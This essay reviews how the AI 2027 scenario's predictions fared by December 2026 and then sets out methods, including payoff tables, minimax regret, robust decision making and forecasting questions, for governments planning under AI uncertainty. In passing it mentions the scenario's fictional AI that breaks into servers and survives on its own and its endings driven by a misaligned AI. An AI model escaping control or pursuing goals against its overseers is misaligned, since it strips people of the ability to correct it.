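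The *AI 2027* team responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the story. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive on the team, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. In the story, it arrives in August 2027.

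The 1.7 is easy to reproduce. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI's share is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

The five-month figure is less certain. AI 2027 applies its multipliers only to algorithmic progress, which it counts as about half of AI progress. If AI speeds up only that half, an overall multiplier of 1.72 requires algorithmic progress to be 2.4 times as fast. In the story, the algorithmic multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and is rising from 2 to 3 by January 2027. By this rougher estimate, Anthropic is a month or two ahead of the story. With METR's low figure of 1.3, the same calculation gives 1.5, and Anthropic would be at least eight months behind.

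Several results support the lower figures. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data were analysed, and was only 1.4 when it included every developer's models. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's general estimate of 14, a difference of only 17%.

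Outsiders also can't check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

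Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought people should have expected the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, although the companies had been describing a larger one for months. Even so, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

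The research speed-up, AI 2027's weakest forecast in February, has therefore probably caught up with the scenario at one company. It is much less clear that it has moved ahead of the scenario, or that it has caught up at every company.

### Coding and research tasks

In the scenario's chapter on early 2026, Agent-1 solves well-defined coding problems extremely quickly but is bad at even simple long tasks and needs careful management. The authors consider this chapter very accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

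Figures from OpenAI fit the description well. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the share of tasks that agents completed unaided:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
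|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The main ideas behind the latest models still came mostly from people.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data on OpenAI's agents as evidence against the scenario. The length of real research tasks that the agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening every month.

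Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* helps explain the disagreement. It puts the 50% time horizon at around 20 times METR's figure on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check, but at only a half to a third of METR's figure on a typical internal task at an AI company. Unlike Naam, Redwood saw no rapid growth in the gap between METR's figure and the horizon on internal tasks. OpenAI's figures can't easily settle the disagreement, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would keep the success rate down.

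In AI 2027, an AI that can replace all of a company's programmers arrives in March 2027. Nobody has yet reported an AI that can do this. The scenario's superhuman AI researcher follows in August 2027. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, seven months later.

### The rest of the 2026 story

**Cyber ability.** In the story, Agent-1 is already a good hacker. The first sign that an AI could break into servers and survive on its own comes in January 2027, and by February Agent-1's successor is only a little worse at hacking than the best humans. Real events came sooner, with several high-profile hacking incidents involving autonomous agents earlier in 2026, according to The Indian Express. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that at the start of December, three American agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography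 and cybersecurity, and that eight large companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to new encryption.

**Unreleased models.** In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in January 2027. METR found that Anthropic had trained three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased when METR's report appeared, and that these models accounted for much of the acceleration.

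**Theft.** In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, so that prediction isn't due yet. Security at real AI companies has been worse than in the story. By mid-2026 the fictional company OpenBrain is secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, which is level 3 on a scale devised by RAND. In August the authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't reached that level, because neither was secure against current AI agents, though they said the models themselves might be better protected than the companies in general.

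The chapter "China Wakes Up" is the clearest miss. In the chapter, the Chinese leadership starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and sends most new chips to one giant site. The authors thought they would have heard by August if this had happened. Their description of China's position was much more accurate. It put China's best models six months behind and its share of the world's AI computing power at 12%. The Epoch index suggests a gap of four months, though the authors suspect it is larger. They still consider the 12% estimate reasonable.

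**Government.** In the story, the Pentagon quietly buys more from OpenBrain in late 2026, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities only the following February. The real government acted sooner and more openly when its June order made Anthropic block foreigners from its best models. It has been less willing to restrain development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, and President Trump disagreed.

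**Jobs.** In AI 2027, AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026, and the market for junior programmers is in turmoil. Todd reviewed forecasts in October and saw no large effect on employment or GDP. The prediction could still be right, because a poor job market for junior programmers would barely affect national figures.

**Public opinion.** AI 2027 predicted how prominent AI would be in a particular survey, but the survey showed no change. The authors call this their biggest error, though they believe AI is much more prominent than a year ago and wonder whether they chose a poor measure.

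| Prediction | Date in the story | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical and commercial** | | |
| AI automates much routine coding | Early 2026 | On time |
| AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress | By January 2027 | Late until mid-2026, now probably on time or early at Anthropic |
| AI becomes a serious hacker | 2026 to February 2027 | Early |
| Best models stay inside the company | January 2027 | Early |
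| Largest company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | Early, at about $65 billion |
| **Social and political** | | |
| Companies keep out criminals and insiders | Mid-2026 | Late |
| China nationalises AI research | Mid-2026 | Absent as of August |
| Washington treats AI as a top security matter | February 2027 | Early, in a different form |
| AI takes some jobs | Late 2026 | Late, or too small to see |
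| The public pays much more attention | 2026 | Late by the chosen survey |

AI 2027's technical and commercial forecasts have been more accurate than its social ones, as with Kokotajlo's 2021 story and Aschenbrenner's essays. The social errors run in both directions. Washington moved earlier than AI 2027 predicted and Beijing later, so a reader can't correct the political forecasts by adding a year. A pace multiplier makes sense for a number that rises steadily, but it can't measure errors about events like nationalisation, which either happen or don't.

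### How other forecasters did

Todd thinks *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts of the period. He had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members:

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
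| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Experts appear to have greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

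Forecasters in a separate survey, AI 2025, made some of the same mistakes as the *AI 2027* team. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the result was 81%. Since other forecasters also overestimated progress on this benchmark, the scenario's miss there doesn't suggest that its forecast was unusually reckless. The survey's forecasters also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. The revenue forecast in *AI 2027* was more accurate for 2025, but by September 2026 it was too low as well.

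Company leaders, by contrast, expected progress to come sooner than it did. Anthropic predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered unlikely. The post credited Anthropic for making a prediction but called for a more precise one with earlier milestones. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. By that rule, progress was 0.33 to 1 times as fast as they predicted. It was 0.7 to 0.9 times as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, so that scenario was about as optimistic as the more accurate leaders.

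Unlike the surveys, *AI 2027* also gave readers a mechanism. None of the forecasts in the table would have given a reader reason to watch how much AI was helping AI researchers. But most forecasts in Todd's review were about benchmarks and revenue, so we can't tell from them whether the *AI 2027* team was also better than other people at predicting what governments would do.

### Do institutions set the pace?

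The weak results on jobs and politics could mean that these effects are a little late. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a different explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and accept that it may automate AI research. But they argue that when society feels the effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

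Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said in January that the real world's enormous inertia would delay any complete change in society. He also thought a scenario like *AI 2027* would require AI with many more practical skills.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports the view that institutions adopt AI slowly. AI passed the benchmarks years earlier than predicted, but employment hardly changed. A hospital or a ministry has to rewrite its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model does little to speed this up. But some institutions clearly adopt AI quickly, since business spending on it has grown faster than in nearly all forecasts, including AI 2027's.

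The argument is also stronger against some parts of *AI 2027* than others. The takeoff happens inside one company, which already uses AI for everything it can and needs nobody's permission to run another experiment. Slow adoption by hospitals and ministries wouldn't delay the takeoff, but it would delay the later chapters, in which AIs run much of the economy and the government. Kapoor and his co-authors could therefore be right about the effects on society while the *AI 2027* team is right about research. Their disagreement is over whether superintelligence, if it came, would have to wait for institutions or could get round them, and nothing that happened in 2026 is evidence either way.

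### What remains untested

No one can assess the second half of *AI 2027* yet because its milestones, from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, all fall in 2027. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, but twice the old speed is far below the multipliers of 25 and 250 in the takeoff forecast. Both endings are even further off, and they depend on claims about what a misaligned AI would want and how a frightened committee would vote. The scenario's good record on revenue and coding is hardly any evidence for either claim.

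The pace multiplier also makes the story harder to refute. If March 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, AI 2027 can still be defended on the grounds that events are running at 75% speed and the milestone is due in November. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because AI 2027 said beforehand that events within 2027 could go up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, though, the story's twelve months of takeoff would last five years, and readers would have to wait into the 2030s to find out it was wrong. Research speed-up offers an earlier test, since in the story it reaches 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March. If METR or another outside group measures it again in mid-2027 and it is still close to 2, that will be strong evidence against the explosive part of the forecast, whatever the benchmarks show.

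## Using scenarios to make decisions

A government that wants its own AI data centres by 2030 has to order them before it knows whether *AI 2027* was right about the takeoff. Scenarios can help it decide whether to order them, but planners disagree about whether it also needs to estimate how likely each scenario is.

### The dispute over probabilities

In 2000 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, made with six computer models. The scenario team maintained that nobody could say how likely any scenario was. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in 2001 that leaving out probabilities gave governments no guidance. That July, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001), by two members of the scenario team, argued that researchers should study every possible outcome and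 not guess which was most likely.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, set out the case against probabilities more fully. They start from "deep uncertainty", in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its inputs are or how to rank the outcomes. Their argument relies on these premises:

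- Past data can't supply the probabilities that matter most. Temperature records help with the physics of the climate, but economies and technologies change over time and affect one another.
- People treat a number as more solid than the guess behind it. A government may then prepare for too narrow a range of futures.
- Officials find experts most credible when the experts' probabilities fit the policies they already favour.

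The Government Office for Science reasons similarly about AI. It distinguishes risk from uncertainty, which it says more data or calculation can't resolve. Its scenarios also leave out British policy, so a probability assigned to any of them would describe a world in which Britain does nothing.

Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, restated the case for assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios. Risk is probability multiplied by consequences, he argued, and officials need both to weigh climate change against housing or clean water. If experts refuse to give odds, politicians will guess what the experts think. Schneider asked his opponents why they weren't all working to stop the next 10-kilometre asteroid, and said it was because they knew the odds, about one in 100 million a year. He accepted that probabilities for emissions would be subjective and was willing to publish them labelled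 as low-confidence.

He was right about what users do. They treated RCP8.5, for example, as "business as usual." Britain's health department kept only the three more advanced AI futures, which in effect gave the other two a probability of zero.

The best reply to Schneider is that the experts' probability estimates may be poor too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, subject experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores AI later reached on three benchmarks, and superforecasters had assigned only 9%, 7% and 20%. A government that relied on the superforecasters would have prepared for slower progress.

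But people could discover that error only because the forecasters had written their numbers down. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, add that the best forecasters in the IARPA tournament scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. They also concede that forecasts of political events three to five years ahead are hard to tell from random guessing. Schneider's argument is therefore strongest for the next year or two and the scenario authors' for 2100, so neither is at its strongest for AI in 2030.

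### One decision and three futures

Here is an invented example. A medium-sized country can wait, join an international partnership that shares computing capacity, or build its own. Officials score each option from the country's point of view, combining costs, growth and security:

| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Very fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 0 | −10 |
| Join the partnership | 4 | 5 | −2 |
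| Build | −3 | 6 | 4 |

Waiting saves money if AI progress slows, and leaves the country dependent on others if it speeds up. To compare the options, the officials multiply each score by the probability of that future and add the results. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the partnership scores

0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 3.7.

Different probabilities favour different options:

| Slow, continued, very fast | Wait | Partnership | Build |
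|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, 10%, 5% | **4.6** | 3.8 | −1.8 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 2.6 | **3.7** | 0.4 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | −2.8 | 2.0 | **3.4** |

A planner who has read only a scenario about very fast progress looks only at the last column of the first table and decides to build. That decision assumes very fast progress, though the planner may not realize that this is a forecast. If progress is slow instead, the country ends up 9 points worse off than if it had waited.

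Even a full set of scenarios can push people towards an option. Two of the five British futures have slow progress, two have continued progress and one has a takeoff. An official who treats all five as equally likely gives these outcomes probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, which favour the partnership. The same official would choose to build if given only the three futures that the health department kept.

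### Minimax regret

The officials can also choose without any probabilities. Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same future. Under very fast progress, for example, building scores 4 and waiting scores −10, so the regret from waiting is 14. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest:

| | Slow | Continued | Very fast | Largest regret |
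|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Join the partnership | 2 | 1 | 6 | **6** |
| Build | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The partnership wins, although it isn't the best option in any of the three futures. This suits a government whose ministers can't agree on the odds and want to avoid a disastrous mistake.

But the method has serious weaknesses. It gives a future the same weight whether its probability is 40% or one in a million. Its result also depends on which futures the planners include. If they left out the slow future, building would have no regret and the method would choose it.

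An option that the officials reject can still change which of the other options they should choose. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would score −12, 0 and 12. Its largest regret is 18, so the officials reject it. But 12 is now the best possible score under very fast progress, which raises the partnership's largest regret to 14. The largest regret for building stays at 9, so the officials should now build.

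### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed robust decision making, which starts with the options and leaves the question of likelihood until late. Lempert and colleagues contrast it with "predict-then-act", in which experts first agree on probabilities and then calculate the best policy. The method works roughly like this:

1. List the options that are really available.
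2. Have a computer generate thousands of plausible futures by varying the assumptions, and score every option in each.
3. Take a promising option and separate the futures in which it does well from those in which it does badly.
4. Find out what the bad futures have in common, and look for a cheap way to protect the plan against them.
5. Ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another option became better.

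Lempert and Michael Schlesinger compared strategies for cutting emissions in the near term. The best choice depended on the probabilities of severe climate damage and highly variable weather, and hardly at all on the other uncertainties they examined. Policymakers could therefore concentrate on those two probabilities.

The fifth step also works for the invented country. Building beats the partnership only if

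8 × P(continued) + 13 × P(very fast) > 7.

If everyone accepts a 30% probability of continued progress, the partnership is the better choice unless the probability of very fast progress is above about 35%. A minister who puts that probability at 5% and one who puts it at 30% can therefore both support the partnership. They only need to agree that it is below 35%, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

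The scores are guesses too, and changing one can change the choice. If the leading partner cut off access under very fast progress, the partnership might score −9 instead of −2. The partnership's largest regret would then rise to 13, and minimax regret would favour building. Washington's June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that such a cutoff is a realistic danger. The country could protect itself by putting some of the shared computers within its borders, or by securing land and a grid connection so that it can build later.

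Lempert and colleagues admit that robust decision making is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act, because analysts choose the models, the ranges and the options. They recommend asking what the analysts left out that could make the favoured plan fail. They also think predict-then-act is probably better when science can define a problem tightly or a government has few ways to protect itself.

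### Stress-testing a plan

Stress-testing works similarly but needs only a workshop. The Government Office for Science recommends testing a plan against all five of its scenarios and asking what would help or hinder the plan, who would gain or lose, and what officials should start, stop or change today. It recommends giving priority to actions that would help in several scenarios.

The partnership would fare very differently across the British set:

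- In Slow Burn, competition keeps AI affordable. The partnership adds little, but the country loses little by joining.
- In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and access to the best systems sometimes depends on a country's political alignment. The terms of the partnership matter a great deal.
- In Take-Off, Washington gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance limited access several months late, and the public waits several months more. Britain belongs to the alliance, but France and Germany don't, so the same partnership could be worth much less to them.

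The Office also suggests testing plans against sudden shocks, including the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work. One example is a system of safety checks agreed between governments and AI companies, which might fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose AI in every use. Officials could apply this test to a plan that has already passed in all five futures, since those futures may share an assumption.

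A stress test can reveal weaknesses without showing which are worth paying to fix. If guarding against Take-Off costs as much as a new hospital, ministers will ask how likely Take-Off is, but the Office's scenarios don't include that probability. Ministers can at least work out how likely it would have to be to justify the cost.

### Warning signs

The country could join the partnership now and build later if AI progress speeds up. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance which events would lead them to reconsider a plan. For example, they suggest revising assumptions once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

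The second of these needs a better definition. Half of AI research could mean half the tasks, half the working hours or half the valuable ideas. OpenAI's agents already do close to half the tasks, at least among short ones, but they don't produce close to half the valuable ideas.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and many other milestones without a dramatic change in policy, partly because people disagreed at the time about what the milestones meant. A practical compromise is for a warning sign to require a meeting by a fixed date, with the cost of each option estimated beforehand.

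Different policies also need different warning signs. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on AI's demonstrated capabilities, even before any product offers them. For help to displaced workers, they would watch jobs and wages, but they point out that retraining schemes and unemployment insurance take years to set up. Similarly, if data centres take three years to build and the country needs them by the end of 2030, a warning sign in 2029 would come too late.

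### Turning scenarios into questions

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting to get earlier warnings. Planners first write contrasting long-term scenarios. They then write a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would differ between the scenarios, and ask skilled forecasters for probabilities. As the forecasts change and events settle the questions, the planners revise their view of which future is coming and write new questions.

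Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

Scoblic and Tetlock apply the idea to four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". Their questions for the "Triumphant" scenario include whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and whether China would control a particular island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020. Any single answer would be weak evidence, but if all the forecasts moved the same way, Washington might reconsider its strategy.

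Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements. Scoblic and Tetlock see several advantages in forecasting questions over such lists. The questions' exact wording makes it harder for analysts to read their own expectations into events, and a varied set of questions keeps a single dramatic event from counting too much. Forecasts can also change before the event happens. This is probably the most valuable advantage for a government that needs years to build something.

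### Three questions about AI

Planners could derive questions like these from documents about AI, with 31 December 2027 as the deadline:

1. Will METR have published a 50% time horizon whose lower error bound is above 167 hours, a month of working time? In the British set, AI handles software tasks lasting days in the slow futures, a month or longer in the continued ones, and any length in Take-Off. If METR stops publishing horizons, the question is void.
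2. Will an outside evaluator with access to a company's internal data have estimated that AI makes its models improve at least three times as fast? Three is the threshold for automated research in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*.
3. Will the best open-weight model be more than 12 months behind the best closed one on Epoch's index? In both slow British futures the gap narrows. It is about 18 months in Transformation Economy, and open models fall further behind in Take-Off.

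The third question adds variety to the cluster because it is about who has access to AI. It is also directly relevant to the decision, since a country that can download good models has less reason to fear losing access to American ones.

The planners now have to estimate how likely a "yes" is in each future. These figures are invented:

| | Slow | Continued | Very fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 10% | 50% | 90% |
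| Research three times as fast | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Open models a year behind | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Suppose the officials begin with 60%, 30% and 10% for the three futures. The chance of a "yes" to the first question is then

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.30.

Slow progress contributes 0.06 of that 0.30, so its probability after a "yes" is 20%. The probability of continued progress rises to 50% and that of very fast progress to 30%. After a "no", the probabilities are about 77%, 21% and 1%, in the same order. In the invented table, building is the better choice after a "yes" and waiting is better after a "no", so the question is well worth asking.

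The officials can decide before they know the answer. If they weight the two sets of probabilities by the current forecast, the partnership remains the best choice as long as the chance of a "yes" is between about 7% and 85%. They could agree now to meet again if the forecast passes 85%.

Combining the answers is harder, because the answers to the first two questions probably wouldn't be independent within each future. An AI that can do a month's work is also likely to speed up research. If the answers were independent, a "yes" to both would raise the probability of very fast progress from 10% to 64%, but since they probably aren't, the officials should raise their estimate by less.

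### Attempts so far

The Forecasting Research Institute has done much of this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms every software engineer and independently finds cures for cancer. The results looked like probabilities for the scenarios, with 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

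But the panel had answered a different question, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out. The experts had estimated what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the more exact wording, in which the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the institute agreed to correct the description.

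The difference matters for decisions. One expert might be sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of panelists will still call it rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance that all the panelists will call it rapid. Both would answer 23%, but only the second has much reason to prepare for rapid progress.

LEAP also forecast nearer signposts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened in 2026. A forecast for 2040 gives little idea of how surprising that was, so it is useful to ask about the next year or two as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the panel forecast both METR's time horizon in the near term and the arrival of the rapid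 scenario. To connect the two, a planner would also need to know what time horizon each panelist expects if the rapid scenario is coming.

Others have forecast what would follow from a scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters judged an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity to be about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% under rapid progress and 0.08% under slow progress. A planner could use such figures to fill in a payoff table. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot that METR and the institute ran to find out where experts disagree most about the effects of AI-accelerated research.

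A workshop run by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute came closer to the full procedure. Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes four possible worlds in 2030, for which participants found indicators and then made forecasts. Only about 20 people took part, with five or six answering each question, so a different group could easily have produced different numbers.

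No one seems to have published the whole cycle for AI, in which forecasters answer questions based on contrasting scenarios and then revise their probabilities once the outcomes are known. Scoblic and Tetlock think the main obstacle is organisational, because daily business keeps officials' attention on the present. Sarma and colleagues likewise expect that senior officials will have to order the work. The Government Office for Science could start by attaching a dozen dated questions to its five futures and publishing the forecasts every few months.
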